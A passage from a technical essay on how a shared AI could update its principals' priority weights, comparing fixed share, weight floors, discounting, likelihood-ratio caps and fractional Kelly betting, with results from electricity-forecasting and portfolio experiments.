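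The penalty for a switch is thus the logarithm of one over the floor. With two principals and a rate of 0.02, it is ln(100), or about 4.6 nats. The penalty for a day without a switch is at most about 0.020 nats.

In the running example, a pool with both weights frozen at one half also loses about 0.020 nats a day to Alice, so this bound on the daily loss doesn't guarantee that fixed share does better than a pool that never learns. However, the proof uses slightly too low a chance of staying with the same principal, because it leaves out draws that pick him again. With two principals the true chance is 0.99, which lowers the bound to 0.010 nats a day. The typical loss is about 0.006 nats a day.

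For the 2,000 days with one change, the bound at a rate of 0.02 is about 46 nats, and the typical loss is around 14. The Bayesian pool loses about 81.

The principals may also want to know how the AI has done recently. The same argument can start on any day because Bob's weight is never below a/d. Over any 100 days, a fixed-share pool with a rate of 0.02 loses at most about 6.6 nats relative to Bob's forecasts. After the change on day 1,000, the Bayesian pool loses about 8 nats relative to them every 100 days for most of the period.

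*A Closer Look at Adaptive Regret* (Adamskiy, 2014) reports a proof that no algorithm can have better guarantees than fixed share on all time intervals. Two other approaches also turned out to be fixed share. One adds imaginary experts that stay inactive until a later date, and the other keeps restarting existing algorithms and combines the results.

### What happens to Bob's weight

Suppose the rate is 0.02 and every observation for a long time is "yes". Each "yes" multiplies the odds against Bob by 1.5, but sharing then returns some weight to him. His weight settles where the two effects cancel, at about 0.029, nearly three times the floor. If the observations then turn to "no", eight in a row raise his weight above one half. Under the ordinary Bayesian update, a run of 50 "yes" observations takes 50 "no" observations to undo.

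Real runs are more mixed than this. The last two columns of the table give rough long-run averages when Alice is right and 60% of observations are "yes". "Cost" means the pool's extra log loss compared with Alice's own forecasts.

| Sharing rate | Floor | Bob's weight after a long run of "yes" | "No" observations in a row to pass one half | Bob's average weight | Average cost per day, in nats |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
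| 0 (Bayesian) | 0 | Near 0 | One more than the run of "yes" | Near 0 | Near 0 |
| 0.001 | 0.0005 | 0.0015 | 15 | 0.03 | 0.0005 |
| 0.02 | 0.01 | 0.029 | 8 | 0.2 | 0.006 |
| 0.1 | 0.05 | 0.13 | 4 | 0.37 | 0.013 |
| 1 (frozen) | 0.5 | 0.5 | Never passes it | 0.5 | 0.020 |

At a rate of 0.02, Bob's average weight is 20 times his floor. Even when Alice is right, four days in ten favour him, and his weight can rise a lot on a few of those days. The floor is therefore a poor guide to how much influence a losing principal keeps under fixed share.

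If the true frequency changes to 0.4, Bob draws level in two or three weeks at this rate.

### Sharing compared with a floor

This literature calls the previous section's floor, with the raised weights carried forward, the projection update. Herbster and Warmuth (2001), in *Tracking the Best Linear Predictor*, introduced the technique of moving the weights back into a permitted region after each round. Here the region contains every set of weights that respects the minimum, and the AI moves to the nearest such set, as measured by Kullback-Leibler divergence. Robinson and Herbster show that the floor's rule produces this nearest set.

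Cesa-Bianchi and colleagues analysed projection and sharing together, for losses between 0 and 1, and found almost equal bounds. With a minimum weight of a/d, each switch adds a term proportional to ln(d/a) to both bounds. Days without a switch add a small term, which is slightly smaller for sharing.

The analysis also covers gradual change, because the comparison forecaster can be a mixture of experts that shifts over time. The penalty for switching is proportional to the weight moved, so a mixture that goes steadily from all Alice to all Bob over a month is penalized for one switch rather than thirty.

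Although the bounds are close, the two updates affect Bob's weight very differently. With the same floor of 0.01, his average weight is about 0.04 under projection and 0.2 under sharing. If his weight is 0.05 after the Bayesian step, projection doesn't change it, while sharing adds 0.009, and sharing adds a similar amount on most days. After a long run of "yes", Bob's weight needs 12 "no" observations to pass one half under projection and eight under sharing.

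Projection also loses much less while nothing changes, about 0.0007 nats a day, but it loses roughly 2 nats more at each change. In this example, its total loss is lower when changes are more than about a year apart. Robinson and Herbster prove that projection always moves the weights less than sharing does, given the same starting point and the same minimums. They have in mind investors who pay a fee on every trade, but smaller moves would also matter to an AI that has to abandon half-finished projects when its priorities shift.

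### Choosing the rate

The bound is lowest when the sharing rate equals the proportion of steps at which the best forecaster changes. With one change in 2,000 days, that rate is about 0.0005, and the bound falls from 46 nats to 10. A rate of 0.02 would be suitable if the best forecaster changed every 50 days.

The principals need to agree on how often the AI shares weight, as well as how much it shares each time. An AI that makes 1,000 observations a day and shares 2% of the weight after each one would largely forget a principal's record within minutes or hours.

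According to Koolen and de Rooij, fixed share has two drawbacks. A badly chosen rate adds loss on every step, and the regret keeps rising even if the switches stop. One remedy they describe is to lower the rate over time, roughly as one divided by the number of observations so far. Each switch then adds about the logarithm of that number to the loss, and nobody has to guess the rate. Another is to have the AI learn the rate. In a method from Volf and Willems, it estimates how often switches occur and, over T days, loses at most ln 2 + ½ ln T more than fixed share with the best rate chosen in hindsight. For 2,000 days, that is about 4.5 nats. Bousquet, in *A Note on Parameter Tuning for On-line Shifting Algorithms*, likewise finds that tuning the rate automatically adds no more loss than estimating the bias of a coin.

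*Safe Portfolio Learning from Untrusted Predictions* (2026) extends fixed share by running it at several rates side by side and giving more weight to the rates that have worked. *Policy-Controlled Generalized Share* (2026) lets both the rate and the division of the shared weight change from step to step, with ordinary fixed share as a special case.

These methods improve forecasts, but they weaken the guarantee to Bob. If Alice keeps being right, the learned rate falls, and Bob's floor falls with it. If the rate is one divided by the number of days, his floor is 0.0005 on day 1,000 and 0.00005 on day 10,000. Principals who want fixed share to protect their influence should therefore agree on a minimum rate, even if they let the AI learn a higher one.

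### Remembering who was right before

Equal sharing is wasteful when there are many experts and only a few are ever good. The computer scientist Yoav Freund posed this as an open problem in 2000. Suppose the best expert keeps changing, but is always one of the same three out of 100. Identifying one of 100 experts takes ln 100, or about 4.6 nats of information, while identifying one of three takes only ln 3, or about 1.1. The problem is whether the AI, once it has found the three, can switch between them using only the smaller amount.

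Bousquet and Warmuth (2002), in *Tracking a Small Set of Experts by Mixing Past Posteriors*, solved the problem by having the AI divide the shared weight according to the weights the experts held in the past, rather than equally. The simplest version averages all the past weights, and a version with better bounds counts recent ones more. An expert who had the most weight last year then gets much of the shared weight and recovers quickly when he is right again. The bounds still contain an extra term because they in effect count each switch twice.

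Robinson and Herbster reduced this extra loss. They also give a projection version in which each expert has its own minimum weight based on past performance, so an expert that once did well gets a higher minimum than one that never has.

For a group of principals, mixing past weights rewards a good record but does little for someone who has yet to build one. In the simplest version, the only fixed guarantee comes from the equal weights at the start. After 1,000 days, those weights make up only a thousandth of the average, so with two principals and a rate of 0.02, Bob's guaranteed weight is 0.00001. The method makes more sense for choosing between forecasters than for guaranteeing every principal some influence.

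### Experts don't eat cake

The theory treats experts as sources of predictions. An expert's weight doesn't matter to him, whereas a principal's weight determines what the AI does for him. The regret bound limits the log loss of the pooled forecast, not the utility Alice or Bob might lose.

Robinson and Herbster's investment example shows why the guarantee doesn't carry over to priorities. They treat each expert as an asset, the weights as a portfolio, and the loss as minus the logarithm of the portfolio's return. Sharing means regularly selling a little of whatever has risen and buying whatever has fallen. The investor owns all the assets, so she cares only about the total. When the weights are priorities, sharing takes weight from Alice and gives it to Bob, and neither of them owns the total.

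The fixed-share update can reduce the principals' expected utility much more than it worsens the forecasts. Suppose a new cake arrives every day, the AI can divide it finely, and each principal's utility is the logarithm of their share. Under the Bayesian update, Alice expects, by her own beliefs, to get almost all of every cake in the long run. With a sharing rate of 0.02, she expects about 0.27 nats less per cake, which is as bad as losing 24% of her share. Bob expects the same loss by his own beliefs. The same sharing rate worsens the forecasts by only about 0.006 nats a day. Giving Bob a weight of 0.2 moves the pooled forecast only from 0.6 to 0.56, but it takes a fifth of Alice's cake.

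If Alice is right, the fixed-share update still gives Bob about a fifth of the cake on average, whereas the Bayesian update would soon leave him with almost none. With the original cake, which the AI can only halve, he gets at least half on roughly one day in five.

Fixed share also moves priorities when there is no evidence to justify it. Suppose Bob's weight has fallen to 0.029 and he and Alice then agree about everything for 34 days. Bayes' rule would leave the weights unchanged. Sharing at a rate of 0.02 halves the gap between them, so Bob's weight rises to about 0.26. This is harmless in a pooled forecast, because the weights have no effect while the forecasts agree. But if the weights are priorities, Alice loses about half the weight she won from bets that both of them accepted.

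For the same reason, a fixed-share policy is generally not ex ante Pareto optimal. Sharing moves the ratio between the weights towards one after every step. As with a binding floor, no choice of starting weights can reproduce this effect across all possible observations.

It can also give the AI a reason to hurry. Suppose the AI starts those 34 days with flour for one cake, which it can bake now or at the end. A cake baked now would go mostly to Alice, while one baked later would give Bob too much, judged by today's weights. An AI that maximises today's weighted sum would therefore bake now unless waiting made the cake more than about 20% bigger. Under Bayes' rule the weights would stay the same, so the AI could wait for the bigger cake.

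### Keeping two sets of weights

A designer can avoid much of this by giving the AI separate weights for forecasting and for priority. The forecasting weights follow the fixed-share update, at a rate suited to how often the world changes. The priority weights follow whatever rule the principals have negotiated, such as the Bayesian update with a floor. Bob's forecasts can then regain influence within weeks of a change without reducing Alice's share of the cake.

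What this gives up depends on how the AI uses the pooled forecast. If the AI still judges each principal's utility using that principal's own beliefs and lets the priorities follow Bayes' rule, Critch and Russell's theorem holds in full. But then the pooled forecast plays no part in the AI's choices and is useful only for other tasks, such as checking whether an outcome guarantee has been met.

The AI could instead plan with the pooled forecast and keep the priorities fixed, like Harsanyi's planner, which has one set of beliefs and constant weights. No principal could then lose priority by forecasting badly, but the principals also couldn't make any of the bets they wanted, including the one on the cake's colour.

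Bob may also dislike the plans. Take the earlier example of the well, which costs Alice 10 units and is worth 20 to Bob if there is water (a 90% chance by his beliefs and 10% by hers). If the AI gives them equal priority and uses Bob's beliefs, it digs. With forecasting weights of 0.8 for Alice and 0.2 for Bob, the pooled chance of water is 26%. The well's expected value to Bob is then 5.2 units, less than its cost to Alice, so the AI doesn't dig. By Bob's beliefs, he loses an expected 18 units. If Alice's beliefs are right, he loses only 2 on average, and the AI has saved her 10.

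One compromise is to update priorities by Bayes' rule but plan with the pooled forecast. This preserves the bet on the cake's colour, because the robot already knows the colour when it divides the cake, so it needs no forecast. But it doesn't prevent weight collapse, so Bob would still need a floor or an outcome guarantee. The robot would also use his remaining priority on plans he may think are mistaken. Those plans may serve him better if his forecasts are poor, but he would have to accept this arrangement before he had any reason to think they were.

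## Do discounting old evidence and capping likelihood ratios prevent collapse?

Floors and fixed share let the Bayesian step happen and then hand some weight back to whoever is losing. A designer could instead soften the step itself, so that evidence moves the weights less. This is easiest to follow in log odds, the logarithm of Alice's weight divided by Bob's. Under Bayes' rule,

new log odds = old log odds + new log likelihood ratio.

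The AI can discount old evidence by shrinking the old log odds before adding the new term, which stops a gradual decline in a principal's weight. Multiplying every new term by a constant below one only slows the decline. Capping the size of the new term prevents any single surprise from eliminating a principal. Only discounting and capping together guarantee every principal a minimum weight, and that minimum is often tiny.

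### Discounting old evidence

With a discount factor k between 0 and 1, the rule becomes

new log odds = k × old log odds + new log likelihood ratio.

An observation counts in full on the day it arrives, k times as much the next day, k² times as much the day after, and so on. Suppose Alice and Bob start with equal weights and no log likelihood ratio is ever larger than M in either direction. Then the log odds can never exceed

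M + kM + k²M + … = M / (1 − k).

Setting M to 1 in the same sum gives the memory length, 1/(1 − k). However long the AI runs, its past evidence never carries more total weight than that many new observations.

In the running example of daily forecasts (0.6 from Alice, 0.4 from Bob), M is ln(1.5), or about 0.405. With k at 0.9, the log odds stay below 4.05, which is odds of 58 to 1, so Bob's weight cannot fall below 0.017, and only an endless run of "yes" would push it that low. When 60% of observations are "yes", the new terms average 0.081, so the log odds average 0.081/0.1 = 0.81, which gives Bob a weight of about 0.31. The ordinary Bayesian update typically reaches the same weight after ten days, which is the memory length. Discounting therefore holds Bob's weight roughly where the ordinary update would put it after 1/(1 − k) observations.

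| k | Memory length | Lowest possible weight for Bob | His weight at the average log odds | His average weight | Average cost per day, in nats | Days to draw level if the truth switches to 0.4 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.9 | 10 | 0.017 | 0.31 | 0.33 | 0.012 | 7 |
| 0.95 | 20 | 0.0003 | 0.16 | 0.22 | 0.007 | 14 |
| 0.99 | 100 | 2 × 10^−18 | 0.0003 | 0.01 | 0.0002 | 69 |
| 1 (Bayesian) | Unlimited | 0 | Near 0 | Near 0 | Near 0 | About as long as Alice's lead took to build |

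As before, the cost is relative to Alice's own forecasts, and the averages are approximate.

The table shows that the protection weakens quickly as the memory grows. The odds against Bob can reach 1.5 raised to the power of the memory length, so adding ten observations to the memory multiplies the worst-case odds by about 58. At 0.99 his weight is still positive, but 2 × 10^−18 is too small to give him any meaningful influence. Discounting therefore protects a principal only if the memory is short.

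Discounting also shrinks everything else in the log odds, including the contribution of the starting weights. If Alice bargained for a starting weight of 0.8 and k is 0.9, her weight falls to about 0.53 after 22 days even if no evidence comes in. The AI can avoid this by discounting only the evidence and adding the starting log odds back each time. Bob's lowest possible weight is then about 0.004 instead of 0.017, because the agreed odds of 4 to 1 multiply the maximum odds of 58 to 1 that evidence can produce.

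The evidence also fades when the principals agree, as it does under fixed share. If Bob's weight is at its minimum of 0.017 and the two principals then make identical forecasts for a week, his weight rises to about 0.13.

Discounting does not help a principal who assigns probability zero to an event that then happens. The log likelihood ratio against him is infinite, and it stays infinite when multiplied by a discount factor such as 0.9.

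### Forgetting factors in a steel mill

Statisticians use the same rule to combine forecasts from several models. *Online Prediction Under Model Uncertainty via Dynamic Model Averaging* (Raftery, Kárný and Ettler, 2010) applies it to predicting the thickness of a metal strip as it leaves a rolling mill, where the best of several candidate models might change over time.

They started from a hidden state that indicates which model is correct and occasionally switches, much like the hidden coin behind fixed share. Specifying the chance of every possible switch among 17 models would take 289 numbers, and they had little basis for choosing them, so they used a single forgetting factor instead. Before each update, the method raises every model's weight to a power k, slightly below one, and rescales. This multiplies the log odds between any two models by k, which is the same as discounting old evidence.

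Raftery and colleagues set the forgetting factor at 0.99, which gives a memory of 100 samples, or about four metres of strip. Values between 0.97 and 0.995 gave similar results. One of the three initial models soon had almost all the weight, but the others occasionally became important again over the 19,058 samples. In the unstable opening stretch, averaging all 17 models gave a mean squared error of 69, against 78 for the best of the original three. After that, the two did about equally well.

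The second part of their formula matters more to Bob. It adds a small constant to every weight, 0.001 divided by the number of models, so that a freak observation can't make the computer round a weight to zero. This is almost exactly the same as fixed share at a rate of 0.001. In the running example with k at 0.99, it would raise Bob's guaranteed weight before each observation from practically nothing to about 0.0005.

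Later papers are more critical of using a single factor. *Adaptive Dynamic Model Averaging with an Application to House Price Forecasting* (2019) calls tuning it an "inherently limited" way to control how fast the weights adapt, and replaces this part of the method with an algorithm from prediction with expert advice. *Bayesian Ensembling* (2025) tried several factors and found that very strong forgetting worked well on data that changed a lot, while other methods did better on the remaining datasets. All of this evidence comes from forecasting, where no one has a stake in which model gets the weight.

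### Raising each likelihood to a power

The AI could instead raise each principal's probability for an observation to a constant power below one before multiplying it into that principal's weight. This multiplies every log likelihood ratio by the exponent. Unlike discounting, it shrinks each piece of evidence only once, and the remainder counts permanently.

An exponent of 0.5 halves the drift against Bob, so the odds typically take 200 days to reach 3,300 to 1, instead of 100 days under the Bayesian update. Any exponent above zero only postpones the collapse. Such an exponent also doesn't help someone who assigned zero probability to an event that then happens, because zero raised to a positive power is zero.

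The exponent makes the forecasts only slightly worse. For log loss, the analysis by Cesa-Bianchi and colleagues implies that the pool's total loss exceeds the best principal's by at most ln d divided by the exponent, where d is the number of principals. With two principals and an exponent of 0.5, the limit is 1.39 nats over the AI's lifetime, compared with 0.69 for the Bayesian pool. An exponent may therefore suit principals who suspect one another of overconfidence and want to delay large shifts in weight, but it doesn't suit a principal who expects to be on the losing side for decades.

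### Staking only part of one's weight

Similarly, many gamblers who use the Kelly criterion stake only a fixed fraction of what it recommends, which is called fractional Kelly betting. If Alice and Bob both stake a fifth of the recommended amount, each bets 4% of their wealth on the first day instead of 20%. After a "yes", Alice holds 52% of the money and Bob 48%, instead of 60% and 40%.

Beygelzimer and colleagues prove that a bettor who uses a fraction λ behaves exactly like a full Kelly bettor who believes

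λ × (his own probability) + (1 − λ) × (the market price).

They also prove that the price becomes an average of the traders' probabilities weighted by wealth times fraction, so a trader who stakes less has less influence on the pooled forecast. Blending one's own view with the market's can be reasonable. If Bob formed his view from 20 observations and thinks the market's view reflects 80, a standard Bayesian model gives his own view a weight of 0.2. In an online contest called ProbabilitySports, the plain average of all forecasts beat 99.7% of the participants, which also supports giving weight to other people's views.

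When disagreements are small, staking only a fraction of one's wealth has nearly the same effect as using an exponent of the same size. The fraction protects better when disagreements are large, because a bettor who stakes at most a fifth of his wealth can't lose more than a fifth on one event, even one he thought impossible.

Beygelzimer and colleagues simulated 100 traders with random fixed beliefs who bet 150 times on an event with a true probability of 0.5. When the traders bet the full Kelly amount, the price closely followed the frequency of the event so far. When they bet only 0.2 of that amount, the price kept fluctuating and followed a discounted frequency, with a discount factor of 0.96, and wealth stayed more evenly spread. So a market of cautious bettors may forget old evidence much as an AI with a memory of 25 observations would, but the researchers chose the 0.96 factor by hand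 to fit their simulation and don't prove the connection.

Whether a poor forecaster survives in such a market depends on where the truth lies relative to the traders' beliefs. *Betting Strategies, Market Selection, and the Wisdom of Crowds* (Kets, Pennock and colleagues, 2014) proves that if two traders' beliefs are on the same side of the truth, or one of them is exactly right, only the more accurate trader survives. That covers the running example, so Bob still vanishes eventually. With a fraction of 0.2, he initially loses ground at about 0.016 nats a day, a fifth of the usual rate. Once Alice has nearly everything, his blended belief is close to hers and the rate drops to about 0.003 nats a day.

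Now suppose the true frequency is 0.55, between the two forecasts but closer to Alice's. When Alice has almost all the money, the price is close to 0.6 and Bob bets as if he believed 0.56. He starts to win money back because 0.56 is closer to the truth than her 0.6. Bottazzi and Giachini (2016), in *Far from the Madding Crowd*, give the exact condition: both traders survive if each one's blended belief, when the other holds nearly all the money, is closer to the truth than the other's own belief. Here that requires a fraction below about one half. An exponent doesn't produce this recovery, because the principal with the more accurate forecasts gains on average at every level of wealth.

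Survival in this sense is much weaker than a floor. Bottazzi and Giachini prove that when both traders survive, the price repeatedly comes arbitrarily close to each trader's belief. Bob's share must therefore sometimes fall arbitrarily close to zero, though it always recovers. An AI that made an irreversible decision at one of those moments would take almost no account of him.

Keeping both traders can improve the forecast. Kets and colleagues simulated two traders who believed the probability of an event was 0.3 and 0.8, when it was actually 0.6. Under full Kelly betting, the second trader ended up with all the wealth and the price settled at 0.8. With a Kelly fraction of 0.01, both survived and the price averaged about 0.6. Bottazzi and Giachini found that with larger fractions the average price generally differs from the true probability, and their 2016 working paper reports cases where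 one trader's belief was closer than the average price. But in the published version, Bottazzi and Giachini (2019), they conclude that when several traders survive, the average price loses less information than any individual belief.

A principal could also adjust his own fraction. Beygelzimer and colleagues suggest that a trader treat himself and the market as two experts, start with half his confidence in each, and shift it by Bayes' rule. He then gives any sequence of outcomes at least half the probability the market gave it, so he can't lose more than half his wealth. In the shared AI, Bob's weight would never fall below 0.25. The AI's update rule stays the same and Alice doesn't have to agree to anything, but Bob has to be willing to defer to a forecast he thinks is wrong.

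### Capping what one observation can do

Capping likelihood ratios is an idea from statistics, where a standard way to choose between two hypotheses is to multiply the likelihood ratios of all the observations. Huber (1965), in *A Robust Version of the Probability Ratio Test*, pointed out that a single ratio at or near zero or infinity can outweigh all the others. He proposed replacing any ratio above an upper limit or below a lower limit with that limit. He showed that the resulting test has the best possible worst-case performance when the true probabilities may differ somewhat from both hypotheses. Saha and Ramdas (2024), in *Huber-robust likelihood ratio tests for composite nulls and alternatives*, extended the approach to broader hypotheses and to tests that may stop at any time, even when a fraction of the data is arbitrarily corrupted.

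In the frozen-lake test, the first slip cut principal 1's weight to zero, because he had ruled slips out while principal 2 gave each move a 0.2 chance of one. If the likelihood ratio had been capped at 10 and the two had started with equal weights, the slip would have left him with a weight of 1/11. Each move without a slip multiplies the odds in his favour by 1.25, so if a faulty sensor had wrongly reported the slip, 11 clean moves would have been enough for him to regain equal weight.

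But if the ice really is slippery, he goes on losing. A clean move multiplies the odds of principal 2's weight to principal 1's by 0.8, and a slip multiplies them by 10. The average change per step is

0.8 × ln(0.8) + 0.2 × ln(10) ≈ 0.28 nats.

After 25 steps, the odds against principal 1 are typically more than 1,000 to 1. In the running example, capping likelihood ratios at 10 would have no effect, because no observation produces a ratio above 1.5.

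Setting the cap too low can be worse than having no cap. If the cap is below about 2.4, the average change in the formula above becomes negative. Clean moves then count in full for principal 1, but slips count too little against him, so he gradually gains all the weight even though he insists that slips never happen and they actually happen on one move in five. Huber himself warned that the discordant observations "might be a prime source of information".

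Capping the likelihood ratio between each pair of principals can also produce inconsistent updates when there are three or more principals. Suppose an observation favours Alice over Bob by a factor of 8, and Bob over Carol by a factor of 8. It then favours Alice over Carol by a factor of 64. A cap of 10 would reduce the last ratio to 10 but leave the other two at 8, and no set of weights can match all three. The AI can avoid this by capping each principal's likelihood ratio against the pooled forecast instead.

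### Combining a cap with discounting

Discounting needs a limit on the size of each log likelihood ratio, and a cap supplies one. If the cap is C and two principals start with equal weights, the odds between them can never exceed

C raised to the power 1/(1 − k).

The weaker principal's minimum weight is one divided by one plus that number. This holds for any observations, including ones he called impossible.

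The guaranteed minimum weight can be tiny, though. A cap of 10 with k at 0.9 allows odds of 10 billion to 1. Cutting k to 0.5 lowers the limit to 100 to 1, a minimum weight of about 0.01, but shortens the memory to two observations. Guaranteeing a minimum weight of 0.1 with k at 0.9 requires a cap of about 1.25, which weakens every daily observation in the running example.

Typical weights are much higher than the guaranteed minimum. On slippery ice, with a cap of 10 and k at 0.9, the log odds average about 2.8, which corresponds to a weight of 0.056 for principal 1. Discounting and capping together may be enough if the principals care about their usual influence. But a floor or fixed share damages learning less and gives a larger guaranteed minimum, if they want one they can write into a contract.

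### What softer updates give up

When Alice is right, all of these rules make the AI slower to recognise it. The lasting loss comes from discounting, because the AI never accumulates enough evidence to settle the question. With k at 0.9, the pool loses about 0.012 nats a day relative to Alice for as long as the AI runs.

The loss in priorities is again far larger. In the earlier example of a new, finely divided cake every day, setting k at 0.9 gives Alice an expected long-run loss of about 0.45 nats per cake compared with the Bayesian update, equivalent to losing 36% of her share. Bob expects the same loss by his own beliefs.

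Softening the update also generally gives up ex ante Pareto optimality, because Critch and Russell's theorem requires the weights to move by the full likelihood ratios. In the example where Alice and Bob disagree about the cake's colour, the ratio of their weights after red must be 81 times the ratio after green. An exponent of 0.5 or a cap of 3 reduces this factor to 9. Discounting also violates the theorem's requirement by making the order of events matter. Alice and Bob both assign probability 0.24 to "yes, then no" and to "no, then yes", so the theorem requires the same weights after either sequence. With k at 0.9, Bob ends slightly ahead after the first sequence and Alice after the second.

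A related objection is that the error carries forward into later decisions. If Alice and Bob both bet a fifth of the Kelly stake, the first day's price is still correct at 0.5. After a "yes", the Bayesian price is 0.52, but theirs is only 0.504 because too little money has changed hands. Every later price then starts from the wrong distribution of wealth. In a shared AI, small early adjustments can likewise mean that a large decision years later uses weights neither principal would have chosen at the start.

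How much this objection matters depends on what the principals actually believe. If Bob holds the blended forecast because he thinks the others may know something he doesn't, the small changes are the full Bayesian update for his beliefs, and the AI can follow the theorem exactly. But if he is still certain of 0.4 and the designer softens the update anyway, the AI is settling bets at lower stakes than he and Alice would both have wanted.

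## What have experiments with these update rules found?

The losses calculated so far mostly assume two principals whose forecasts never change. Real forecasters get better and worse, and a designer can't know in advance how often the best one will change. Experiments on electricity demand and share prices show how fixed share performs under these conditions. The experts in these experiments are statistical models and trading rules, which, unlike principals, have no stake in the outcome.

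### Forecasting electricity demand

*Forecasting electricity consumption by aggregating specialized experts* (Devaine, Gaillard and colleagues, 2012) compares fixed share with an update that shares no weight between experts, and reports the errors of both rules on two sets of real data.

The first set came from the Slovak branch of the French electricity company EDF. Its 35 experts forecast average demand between 11:00 and noon on 1,095 days from 2005 to 2007. Demand was typically about 700 megawatts. The second set has 24 experts and covers every half hour of 320 days in France in 2007 and 2008, when demand was typically about 56 gigawatts. Each day at noon, the algorithm had to forecast demand for the next 24 hours.

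The update without sharing, called exponential weighting, multiplies each expert's weight by e^(−η × squared error) after each observation, then rescales the weights to sum to 1. The learning rate, η, sets how strongly each error counts. Exponential weighting is Bayes' rule for experts whose forecasts are bell curves of equal width, and a higher learning rate corresponds to narrower curves.

Devaine and colleagues also tried a "gradient" version of each rule, which gives more weight to experts who pull the combined forecast in the right direction. If the combined forecast was too high, the experts with the lowest forecasts gain weight, even if their own forecasts were too low. This favours mixtures in which opposite biases cancel.

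The table gives root mean square errors, in megawatts for Slovakia and gigawatts for France. "Tuned afterwards" means the researchers picked the best settings with hindsight. "Tuned as it ran" means the algorithm always used the settings that had done best so far.

| Rule | Slovakia, tuned afterwards | Slovakia, tuned as it ran | France, tuned afterwards | France, tuned as it ran |
|---|---|---|---|---|
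| Equal average, no tuning | 31.1 | 31.1 | 0.724 | 0.724 |
| Best constant mixture | 29.2 | n/a | 0.683 | n/a |
| Exponential weighting | 30.5 | 31.1 | 0.718 | 0.724 |
| Exponential weighting, gradient | 28.2 | 28.2 | 0.629 | 0.640 |
| Fixed share | 27.0 | 27.8 | 0.632 | 0.658 |
| Fixed share, gradient | 27.2 | 28.5 | 0.598 | 0.623 |

With settings chosen in hindsight, the best form of fixed share beat the best form of exponential weighting by 4% in Slovakia and 5% in France. When the algorithm tuned its own settings, the lead shrank to about 1% and 3%, and in Slovakia the gradient version of fixed share fell slightly behind. Fixed share's performance may have dropped more because it has two settings to learn instead of one.

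Devaine and colleagues report gains of about 5% in Slovakia and 15% in France over the best constant mixture, but their own figures for France give about 12% with hindsight and 9% without it. They also write that the gradient version always did better, but the gradient version of fixed share did worse in Slovakia.

In Slovakia, ordinary fixed share did best when it redistributed 20% of the weight every day, ten times the sharing rate of 0.02 in the earlier examples. Its learning rate was then 500 times the best one for ordinary exponential weighting. Sharing apparently lets a rule react strongly to recent errors because it soon undoes any overreaction. When principals' forecasts differed only a little, a sharing rate of 0.2 would keep their priorities nearly equal and fixed.

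The theoretically recommended settings did badly. In France, the recommended learning rates were so low that the rules behaved almost like an equal average. Principals who based their update rule on a worst-case bound might therefore get weights that hardly change.

Fast-moving weights also helped less as more time passed since they were set. From noon to 21:00, fixed share was clearly more accurate than the best constant mixture, but from 06:00 to noon the next day it was slightly less accurate. An AI that sets its priorities at the start of a long project would probably benefit less from frequent updates than one that can change course every day.

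### When one expert takes over

The French results also show the risk of giving one expert too much weight. Ordinary exponential weighting had an error of 0.718 at its best learning rate and 0.784 at a rate 100 times higher. The second figure is almost exactly the error of the best single expert (0.782), so the algorithm had probably moved nearly all the weight to one model. An equal average of the experts, which takes no account of their records, would have had a lower error.

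The gradient version had an error of only 0.631 at the same high learning rate. So the high error came from rewarding experts for their individual accuracy, not from the learning rate. In Critch and Russell's theorem, each principal's priority also depends on the accuracy of his own forecasts. A designer could use the gradient version to pool forecasts, but it wouldn't settle the bets the principals agreed to.

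Devaine and colleagues plotted the Slovak weights for two well-tuned rules, one with sharing and one without, and both kept using the whole group of experts. The experiment therefore doesn't show how well sharing restores an expert's weight once it has almost vanished.

How to treat experts that resemble one another matters more when combining priorities than when combining forecasts. Of the 24 French experts, 15 were variants of one model, eight were variants of another, and one used a third method. Equal starting weights therefore gave the first family 15/24 of the total. Giving each family a third instead reduced the error of ordinary exponential weighting from 0.724 to 0.696 when the algorithm chose its own learning rate, but made little difference to the gradient version or to fixed share. If principals started with equal weights, a company could similarly get a larger share by registering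 its subsidiaries as separate principals.

The second detail concerns experts that sometimes make no forecast, such as the twelve French models that were inactive in summer. Exponential weighting keeps an inactive expert's record until it returns. The fixed-share version gives the inactive expert's weight to the active ones and treats it as a newcomer on its return. With ten active experts and a sharing rate of 0.02, an expert that once held 90% of the weight could return with 0.2%. This is tolerable in forecasting, because a good expert soon regains weight. But a principal who had no opinion on some question could lose nearly all his priority by staying silent, so a designer who copied this rule would need to preserve the weight of silent principals.

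### Charging for changes of weight

Changes of weight cost nothing in the electricity study, but they can be expensive for investors, as for an AI with half-finished projects.

Liu and Hsieh (2026) include this cost when they evaluate fixed share in *Cost-Sensitive Online Window Size Selection for Portfolio Management*. Each of their experts chooses a portfolio using a different amount of price history, such as the last five or 63 trading days. The algorithm holds a weighted average of these portfolios and pays 0.1% of the value of everything it buys or sells.

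Moving weight can be costly even if no expert changes its advice. Suppose one expert always holds shares in company A and another always holds company B. Neither ever trades, but an algorithm that moves all its weight from the first to the second must sell everything and buy again. Liu and Hsieh therefore add a separate term to their regret bound for changes in the weights. In any one round, sharing can move at most

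a × (1 − 1/n)

of the total weight, where a is the sharing rate and n is the number of experts. For Alice and Bob at a rate of 0.02, that is 1% a day.

In Liu and Hsieh's formula, such a charge mainly lowers the best learning rate and only slightly lowers the best sharing rate. Suppose there are two experts, daily losses are between 0 and 1, and the best expert changes 40 times in 2,001 days. Without a charge, the best sharing rate is 0.02 and the best learning rate is about 0.95. With a charge of 0.2 for moving all the weight from one expert to the other, these fall to about 0.019 and 0.61. With a charge of 2, which is twice the largest possible daily loss, they fall to about 0.017 and 0.17. These settings minimise a worst-case bound, so they may not be the best in practice. They suggest that an AI whose projects lose a lot when interrupted should start by reacting less to each observation.

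Liu and Hsieh compared fixed share with Hedge, their name for exponential weighting. They first simulated 32 stocks over 2,000 days. For the first 1,000 days, returns depended on their average over the previous 63 days, and after that on their average over the previous five days. Fixed share moved its weight to the newly useful expert faster than Hedge did.

On real stock prices, fixed share earned less than Hedge. With the 30 companies in the Dow Jones index, fixed share returned 17.7% from March 2021 to February 2024, and Hedge returned 21.2%. With 481 companies from the S&P 500, fixed share returned 461% from January 2020 to August 2026, and Hedge returned 567%. The largest fall in value from a peak was nearly the same for both rules on each set of stocks.

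These results are weak evidence against sharing. The eight experts' weights stayed nearly equal throughout, so no expert came close to losing its influence. Liu and Hsieh don't separate the cost of moving weight from the effect of holding different portfolios. Hedge may simply have gained by slightly favoring the expert that used 126 days of prices, which did best on the S&P 500. The researchers also left out companies that had joined or left that index, which probably inflated every return, since nobody in 2020 could have known which companies would remain.

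They didn't test a floor either, which might have cost less in trades because it moves less weight than sharing does.

### Experts that return to favour

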